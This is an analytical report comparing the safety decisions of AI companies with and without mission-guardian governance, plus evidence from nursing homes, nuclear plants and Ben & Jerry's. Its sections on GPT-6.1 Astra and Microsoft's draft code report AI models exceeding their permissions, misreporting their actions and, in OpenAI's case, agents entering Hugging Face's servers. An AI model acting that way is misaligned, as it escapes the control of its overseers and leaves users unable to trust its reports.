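### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides later fell out over how the military could use Claude (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

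Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defense contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

The contract itself was small for Anthropic. Its full value was about 1.2% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reported for the company's third quarter of 2026, though Anthropic was earning less when the dispute began. The designation threatened a larger loss, because contractors might find it easier to drop Claude entirely than to keep it out of one part of their business.

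Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in northern California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering seeking further review.

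A company's managers normally negotiate its contracts, and its board can overrule them. Amodei spoke for Anthropic throughout, and neither the board nor the trust is on record as voting on the refusal. Surveillance is arguably more a civil liberties issue than a safety one, but in both cases Anthropic accepted a cost to limit the harm a customer could do with its model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

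According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's shelved model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. The two failings are worse together, because a user who relies on the model's own report might never learn that it had exceeded its permissions.

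OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Canceling the launch cost OpenAI less because its customers already had new models to use. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz recorded in his newsletter *AI #195*, so it may have gone without an improved model for only a month or so.

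Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision to scrap Astra 6.1. Altman or his designee had the authority to approve the release. Nobody has reported that the safety committee asked for a delay or threatened a veto. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and gives OpenAI credit for it, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

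### Anthropic's delay, November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The reassignment may matter more than the six-week delay, because those employees would otherwise have been speeding up the next model.

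Along with the delay, Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait before using new models in its own research and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause on releases could cost more than the training delay, since it has no fixed end and keeps finished products off the market.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, points out that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period in that range. He evidently believes that a company can be somewhat careful on its own but can't do much more unless its rivals join in.

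Even so, Anthropic went further than it had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz concluded from its October prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. He also reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it was unilaterally slowing part of that work.

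It is unclear who made the decision. Amodei writes that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models. "We" could mean the executives, the board or both. No public record shows the trust or a board committee asking for the delay.

### The five decisions compared

| Decision | What was at stake | Who had formal authority | Who seems to have decided | Is a trust, foundation or board committee on record as having acted? |
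| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o after a week of testing | Publicity and a few weeks of sales | OpenAI's leaders, whom the nonprofit's board could reverse | OpenAI's leaders; a lawsuit alleges that it was Altman personally | No |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Freedom to keep training if safeguards fell behind | The board, after consulting the trust | Executives, with the board's approval | Only through the required approval and consultation, whose details are not public |
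| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A $200 million contract and the business of defense contractors | Managers, under the board | Amodei | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An October launch | Altman or his designee; the safety committee could halt a release | Managers | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and pauses general releases | At least six weeks of progress, and sales of new models | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer, under the board | Amodei and other executives | No |

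In all five cases, the visible decision-makers were managers. This is weaker evidence that the guardians had no influence than it looks, because neither company publishes its board minutes. Suppose the public had a 30% chance of hearing about each intervention by a guardian. If guardians had forced all three cautious decisions, the chance of the public hearing about none of the interventions would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Managers might also have acted early because they expected a guardian to object.

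The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested are better evidence that it intervened, but neither can be among these five decisions. The committee did not exist when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra four months after Zico Kolter testified about the requests.

### What would a company that only wanted profit have done?

OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4o when it did and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause do not show that the companies cared only about profit. A purely profit-driven company would almost certainly have launched GPT-4o on the same day, and it would also have dropped the promise, if it had ever made one. But a company would also have dropped the promise if it sincerely believed that pausing while its competitors continued would make the world less safe.

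The refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the hardest decision to explain by profit. A company that cared only about money would probably have accepted them once it was clear that the government might retaliate. But it might still have refused in order to please its staff or its other customers, so this judgment deserves only moderate confidence. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, accepting all lawful uses, though it said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI also has a mission guardian, so having one evidently does not determine how a company responds to such a demand.

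Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could easily have been good business. Companies that give an agent access to their files and software do not want one that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did. OpenAI was also under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in, and another incident could have brought more lawsuits. OpenAI already had a good substitute on sale. A profit-driven company might well have made the same choice, and Google or Microsoft may have quietly dropped models for similar reasons.

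At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, a figure invented for illustration, the six-week delay would cost roughly $0.8 billion in sales, or only about 0.05% of Anthropic's market value at the time. Preventing the theft of a model that cost billions to develop could easily be worth more to shareholders. The delay could cost much more, though, if a rival used the six weeks to win customers who never came back.

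Investors did not seem worried. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. With roughly 17 billion shares, that added about $125 billion to the company's value. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what a delay costs, and investors may have liked the prospect of laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors too. But the rise weakens the argument that only a company specially protected from its shareholders could have afforded to wait.

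A profit-driven company would probably still have started training in November, because few businesses give up six weeks in a close race unless forced to. It would have had even less reason to pause general releases with no end date. I would have little confidence in either guess if Anthropic's misuse filters were bad enough to expose it to large lawsuits, and outsiders cannot judge whether they were.

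### Structure, convictions or outside pressure?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, then voluntarily slowed down in November. It had the same trust and the same chief executive, Dario Amodei, both times, so neither can explain the change by itself. The IPO between those decisions strengthened the founders' control, but investors had not been able to dismiss Amodei before it either.

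OpenAI's structure changed between its two decisions. It had no safety committee when it launched GPT-4o. By the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had a committee with a veto and a legal agreement with two states. OpenAI made the more careful decision under the stronger structure, which fits the view that structure matters. But that decision also came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and two decisions are too few to separate the two causes.

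Outside pressure explains the timing better than company structure does. The two companies are structured differently, yet both became more cautious in the autumn of 2026, after a summer of incidents and growing public alarm. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

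Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. That may be true in the narrow sense that nothing went wrong at Anthropic that month, but the Hugging Face incident probably influenced the decision. In his September essay, Amodei had urged every frontier AI company to act as if that incident "had happened to them", and Anthropic decided to raise standards two months later.

If pressure is the main cause of the caution, it may fade as news coverage does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's old promise to pause was at least meant to be predictable, and the company dropped it in a month with less news coverage.

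The dispute with the Pentagon does not fit this explanation, because the strongest outside pressure on Anthropic was to give in. It most likely refused because of the convictions of Amodei and his colleagues. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead "at many points" for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz says he thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious. The five decisions fit his description better, since Anthropic gave up its most demanding safety promise in the same week that it refused the Pentagon.

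Anthropic's structure may still have helped by protecting the people who held those convictions. Even before the IPO, its outside investors could complain about a fight with the government but could not replace the chief executive who had started it. At a company with an ordinary board, a chief executive with the same beliefs might have refused and lost the job, or given in to keep it.

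## Do companies with a protected mission behave more safely than the others?

If mission guardians make companies safer, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave more safely than Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, which have none. They score higher in two detailed public comparisons, but both scores include marks for governance itself, and the companies differ in much besides their structures.

### Two scorings

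The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

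*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. The researchers, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Vague wording, such as "may consider" a pause, scored less than a firm commitment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process.

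The last column of the table averages the first three groups and leaves governance out.

| Company | Mission guardian | Safety index, overall | Safety index, governance | Frameworks study, overall | Frameworks study, governance | Frameworks study without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C | 33% | 35% | 33% |
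| Google DeepMind | No | C (2.01) | C- | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| Meta | No | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | No | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| xAI | No | F (0.65) | F | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | No framework | No framework | No framework |

The index also covers two Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), and the French company Mistral (0.33). The other frameworks in the study belong to G42 (24%), Amazon (18%), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

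Even the leaders did badly, with no company getting more than a C+ in the index. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could reach 54% just by copying the twelve companies' best practice on each criterion.

Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both scorings. The matching ranks are weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because the institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks.

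### The scores without governance

One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic can earn credit there for its trust and OpenAI for its foundation, so any link between structure and score exists partly because the score includes structure.

Company structure accounts for a small part of the overall score. It is one of four indicators in the governance area, which makes up a sixth of the score, and the other three concern whistleblowing. If an expert weighted the four indicators equally, structure would count for one twenty-fourth of the total. Going from an F to an A on it would then add about 0.17 points, much less than the 2 points by which Anthropic finished ahead of xAI.

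The area on safety frameworks also includes a governance indicator, so a strict comparison leaves out both that area and the one on governance. OpenAI is then only slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. They have the same grades in three of the four remaining areas, and in the fourth, preparing for existential risks, OpenAI has a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Anthropic still leads. Google DeepMind's grades are much closer to OpenAI's than to xAI's, although neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has a mission guardian.

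The circularity is worse in the frameworks study, where governance makes up a quarter of the score. For example, Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. If governance is left out of the score, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, and the two companies' average lead over Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI falls from about 15 percentage points to 11.

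However, a framework is only a set of promises, and Stelling and colleagues warn that they could not check whether companies kept them or whether the procedures worked. They also scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which still contained the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index reviewers' finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Counting Anthropic, which also retreated, two of the four companies have a mission guardian, so a guardian does not seem to protect a written promise very well. Ordinary companies write such promises too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set conditions for halting a model's deployment, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

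### How the models behave in tests

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems, because a company's legal structure doesn't count toward its model's score. The Future of Life Institute collected results from several tests that other organizations designed.

| Test | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
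| HELM Safety (higher is better) | Resistance to harmful requests, and bias | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Refusal of requests that break typical laws and company policies | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Center for AI Safety collection (lower is better) | Lying under pressure, overconfidence, vulnerability to attack and other faults | 34.8 | 42.3 | 57.7 | 47.1 | 56.3 | 54.5 |

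Alibaba Cloud came first in one test and Z.ai in another, though both are ordinary for-profit companies with an overall grade of D-. xAI matched Google DeepMind twice and beat it once, although xAI's overall grade was an F and Google DeepMind's was a C. Anthropic and OpenAI did best in the third row. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, also found that safeguards on their models withstood attacks that defeated those of Google and xAI.

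On balance, the two companies with guardians do better on the tests, but their lead is smaller than in the overall grades. The tests mostly measure how a finished model responds to users. OpenAI's good results would not have helped anyone predict the Hugging Face break-in, which involved unreleased models.

### Google DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 for $600 million. The laboratory's founders later argued that AI was too powerful for an ordinary company to control and that DeepMind should have the same legal structure as a nonprofit, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. They negotiated with Google for about two years.

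Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the founders had also suggested a partial spinout, but that an ethics board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group.

The merged company published the latest version of its safety framework in April 2026. It allows a release only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. It does not identify one body that makes the final decision, describe an audit, or name a board committee to oversee the process. The index's reviewers could not tell who, if anyone, could stop a release against the wishes of Google's executives.

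DeepMind may have lost more independence since then. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to take a role in science and long-term strategy. Fortune (2026) reports that his successor leads the laboratory without the title of chief executive, and that three engineers thought Google was partly absorbing DeepMind. A Google spokesperson disputed this, telling Fortune that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research.

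DeepMind's case helps separate the effect of founders' convictions from the effect of legal protection. Its founders wanted legal protection for a mission, as OpenAI's did, but only OpenAI's got it. If their convictions were all that mattered, the two companies should now behave about equally well. The index grades outside governance roughly fit that prediction, but the frameworks study and FAR.AI's test do not. In the frameworks study, OpenAI leads by about 10 points even without governance. So convictions probably explain some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's good scores, and structure might explain some of the rest. Even this comparison is rough, because of Google's size and wealth.

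### Meta under one founder

Meta used to publish the weights of its leading models, the Llama family. Anyone could download the weights and remove the safeguards, and Meta could not undo the release. It has not published the weights of its newer model, Muse Spark. Withholding them makes misuse harder, but it also stops rivals from using Meta's best work for free, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

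In April 2026 Meta replaced its safety framework with a fuller one that covers loss of control of AI as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under the new framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Both work for a company that Mark Zuckerberg controls. The board has a general duty to oversee compliance, but the framework does not give it a say over releases.

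Meta rose from sixth place in the index in December 2025 to fourth in July 2026, while Zuckerberg's control did not change. The reviewers noticed that Meta showed more interest in the risks of advanced AI after a change of leadership. They also criticized the company for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it.

Founder control can also make a company less safe. In court filings unsealed in January 2026, New Mexico alleged that Zuckerberg had personally approved giving minors access to romantic chatbot companions, despite warnings from his staff. Meta called this account inaccurate and selective. If the allegation is true, the staff had nobody to appeal to, because no one at Meta can overrule Zuckerberg.

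### xAI's lost status and Grok's failures

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. It became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, it still told the court it was a benefit corporation. SpaceX confirmed on February 2, 2026 that it had bought xAI in a deal valuing xAI at about $250 billion. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the business SpaceXAI.

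xAI's record on safety documents is poor. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report in which a developer describes a model and its test results, although it had promised to share such results. Stelling and colleagues found that a draft of its safety framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, left the limits out. The final version does not specify who decides on a release, and it allows for the possibility that a model's benefits outweigh a bad test result. In 2026 xAI did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

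The worst failure came around the start of 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people. Researchers estimated that in less than two weeks it produced about 3 million sexualized images, including around 23,000 of children. On January 4 the company warned users that they would face consequences. Eleven days later it announced technical restrictions on Grok's account on X, but The Guardian found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

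The dates do not support blaming xAI's legal changes for this. The sale to SpaceX came after the scandal had begun. xAI gave up its benefit status more than 18 months before the scandal, and that status had never let anyone overrule Musk. Giving it up did make xAI less transparent, because the company no longer had to report each year on its public benefit, but an annual report is unlikely to have prevented the image generator scandal.

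### A cautious code from Microsoft

An ordinary public company can also adopt cautious rules. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability and task completion. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. The last rule addresses the behavior that led OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

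Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to apply a revised version from 2027, so nobody knows whether its models will follow the code. But Microsoft already scored 28% for treating risks in the frameworks study, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI. Its customers are mostly businesses that want predictable software, which may be reason enough for a company without a mission guardian to write such rules.

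### Why the comparison proves little

Luck is a poor explanation for the two companies' lead. If the twelve companies in the frameworks study were ranked at random, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a 1 in 66 chance of taking the top two places. But they are hardly separate examples, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and took many of its ideas about safety with them.

The bigger problem is selection, because founders who worry about safety are the most likely to choose a protective structure. In a hypothetical group of 200 AI companies, half have worried founders. Those companies score 30% on some measure of safety and the others score 15%, whatever their structure. If 80 of the worried founders and 10 of the other founders set up a mission guardian, companies with a guardian will average about 28% and companies without one about 18%. The guardians have no effect in this example,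 but companies that have one still score almost 11 points higher, which is about the gap that remains in the frameworks study once governance is removed.

The ratings also reward disclosure, and a company can be careful without publishing much. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its index counts whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the four companies that did not answer all finished in the bottom half. Chinese companies may look worse than they are because they follow government rules and standards, whereas American companies publish voluntary commitments.

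If each group had dozens of companies, researchers could compare those of similar size, in the same country and with similar founders, but only two companies have a mission guardian, which is too few.

### OpenAI before and after October 2025

A better test is to follow one company through a change in its structure and compare it with a company whose structure stayed the same. The founders' convictions are then much less likely to explain a difference in behavior, because most of the same people are in charge before and after. The second company helps to separate the effect of the new structure from industry-wide trends.

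One way to test this is to compare OpenAI's safety grades before and after its October 2025 restructuring with those of Google DeepMind, which did not restructure. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. The next edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) raised OpenAI to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C, but it came out on December 2, five weeks after the restructuring, which was too soon to show much change in practice. By July 2026 OpenAI was back at a C, the same grade as a year earlier, while Google DeepMind still had its C, one step higher than a year earlier.

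These grades are too coarse to detect a small effect. The experts also had two new indicators to consider in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered OpenAI's grade even if its conduct did not change.

Other evidence is just as inconclusive:

- **Safety framework.** Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published new versions in April 2026, while OpenAI kept its version from a year earlier. The restructuring evidently did not push OpenAI to keep its rules up to date.
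- **Releases.** OpenAI was more careful with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 than with GPT-4o in 2024, but the Hugging Face break-in could explain that.
- **Lawsuits.** Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Lawsuits often come long after the conduct they concern, so some of it may predate the restructuring.
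- **Departures.** Safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI in February 2026, but Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reports that others left Anthropic at about the same time, and Anthropic had not restructured.

The test therefore shows no clear effect, though it would probably have missed a moderate one. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company both before and after the October 2025 restructuring, and the safety committee already existed, so the restructuring changed less than the long fight over it might suggest. The committee has formally requested a delay twice. If both requests came after the restructuring, they would be some evidence that the new powers mattered, but their dates are not public.

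Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 gives researchers another chance to study this question, because it also changed the company's structure. They could run identical tests on models that Anthropic released before and after the IPO, and do the same for a rival. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a suitable measure, which scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones and does not include governance in the score. This measure covers only one kind of safety, so the researchers would also need to know how long each company tested its models and who could have stopped each release.

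## What do other industries show about ownership and safety?

Other industries offer much larger samples than the two AI companies with a mission guardian. Economists have compared safety records before and after the sales of well over a thousand American nursing homes and dozens of nuclear reactors. None of the buyers had anything like a mission guardian, so these studies mostly show what happens when an owner with a stronger profit motive takes over. The closest precedent for a mission guardian comes from an ice cream company.

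### Private equity and nursing homes

Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit a few years later. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when these funds bought American nursing homes in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*. Their data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which funds bought 1,674 in 128 deals. The patients were 4.2 million people on Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, who came for short stays, usually to recover after a hospital procedure.

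Funds choose which homes to buy, so the homes they own might differ from the rest for reasons other than ownership. The researchers therefore compared each home with itself before and after its sale, and used the other homes to allow for local trends. They found that after a sale, a patient's chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average rate.

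But homes also took in healthier patients after a sale, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers used how close patients live to a home owned by private equity, which strongly predicts whether they go there but is unrelated to how ill they appear to be. Among patients who went to such a home because it was closer, the death rate was 11% higher. If 0.3 points is 2% of the average rate, that rate is roughly 15%, and an 11% increase means about one extra death for every 60 patients. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10% increase, which implied 20,150 extra deaths over twelve years.

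Staffing probably explains part of the increase in deaths. After a sale, nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Homes hired more registered nurses and seem to have kept up care for the sickest patients, so the extra deaths were mainly among patients at lower risk. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell most at homes with large financial liabilities.

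Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully correct for how funds choose homes, and they found small benefits for some patients. Smaller studies they cite had mixed results. A study of five chains in Ohio found little sign of worse care, though it did not measure deaths. Another, by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they faced little. The national study by Gupta and colleagues is the most convincing because it is much larger and measures deaths, but an owner's effect evidently depends on the market.

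### Nuclear plants under competitive owners

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned every commercial nuclear reactor in the United States. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

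Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that utilities sold with reactors that were not sold, before and after the sales. Safety improved at the sold reactors. According to Hausman's (2014) article about the research, they had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power caused by malfunctions and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced considerably more electricity, so the improvement did not come from running them less. However, the safety estimates were noisy because safety incidents are rare.

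The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined one of the measures, unplanned emergency shutdowns, after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect was much smaller, and statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman answered their criticisms in a 2019 *Comment* in the same journal. An insignificant result does not prove the sales had no effect, but neither side found the deterioration critics had expected.

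The sales changed how plants earned money as well as who owned them, so the study can't separate the two effects. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes a study that comes closer. Several Indian states moved their coal-fired power plants into autonomous companies but kept owning them, and forced outages fell by 25%. This result is about reliability rather than safety, but it suggests that changing who manages a plant can matter even if the ultimate owner stays the same.

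### Why profit seems to help in one place and hurt in another

Nuclear plants that utilities sold have a better safety record, and Hausman's explanation is essentially that their new owners bear more of the loss when a plant shuts down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant sells $960,000 worth of electricity a day, and a $5 million repair would cut the chance of a 30-day shutdown by 20 percentage points. The shutdown would lose $28.8 million in sales, so the repair would save an average of about $5.8 million. An owner selling at market prices would make the repair. If regulated prices let a utility pass three-quarters of its losses on to customers, the repair would save the utility only about $1.4 million, and an owner who cared only about profit would skip it.

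A nursing home loses much less when its care gets worse. Patients are often frail, usually go to a nearby home and can't easily tell good care from bad. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that demand responds weakly, if at all, to published quality ratings. The government provides about three-quarters of the average home's revenue. An owner who cuts nursing assistants' hours therefore saves money immediately and may lose hardly any customers. Consistent with this, quality fell mainly at homes that got an above-median share of their revenue from Medicare.

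So a stronger profit motive makes an owner more careful about failures that are expensive for the owner and less careful about failures whose losses fall on other people. Regulators can change which failures are expensive for the owner. Hausman stresses that competition could improve nuclear safety only because a strict regulator could shut down an unsafe plant. Without that threat, an owner might keep running a plant with a worrying fault, because limited liability would spare the owner the full cost of a catastrophe. Owners also have less incentive to make repairs when a plant is about to close, because a repair no longer protects years of future profits.

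Even strict regulation varies with the people who carry it out. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that American nuclear plants far from a regional regulatory office tend to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. The change is small, but the researchers estimate that it corresponds to about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry.

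### Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors

Neither industry shows what happens when someone without a profit motive can overrule the owners. Fried and Reiter have found only one company outside AI that gave people this power over investors whose interests differed sharply from their own, and they describe the case in detail.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 under an unusual division of power. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. Independent directors got nine of the eleven seats on Ben & Jerry's board, and they alone could choose or remove one another. They were responsible for the company's social mission, its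 charitable giving and the integrity of its brand. They could also stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private, though relations were often tense and the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, the directors objected because the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever gave way. The directors also pursued their mission through ice cream flavors that supported causes such as action on climate change.

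The dispute that became public was about Israel. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold the ice cream under license since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territory it controlled beyond its 1967 borders. The directors, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, wanted to end sales in that territory. But Israeli law did not allow a company to sell in Israel while refusing to sell there, so Zinger could comply only by leaving the market altogether.

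On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had the announcement add, against the directors' wishes, that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving him all the rights needed to continue the sales the directors had tried to end. He could sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names, for as long as he wished.

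The directors sued, and Unilever settled that December. It agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent, and to buy ingredients from Palestinian almond farmers. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken these promises and silenced Ben & Jerry's on social media. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out Mittal and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct.

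In July 2026 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, said a funding cut had put its operations at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). In August a federal judge dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit but let claims about payments and governance continue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Later that month Ben & Jerry's added three independent directors with experience in areas like civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn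 in corporate saga*).

### Did the guardians do more harm than good?

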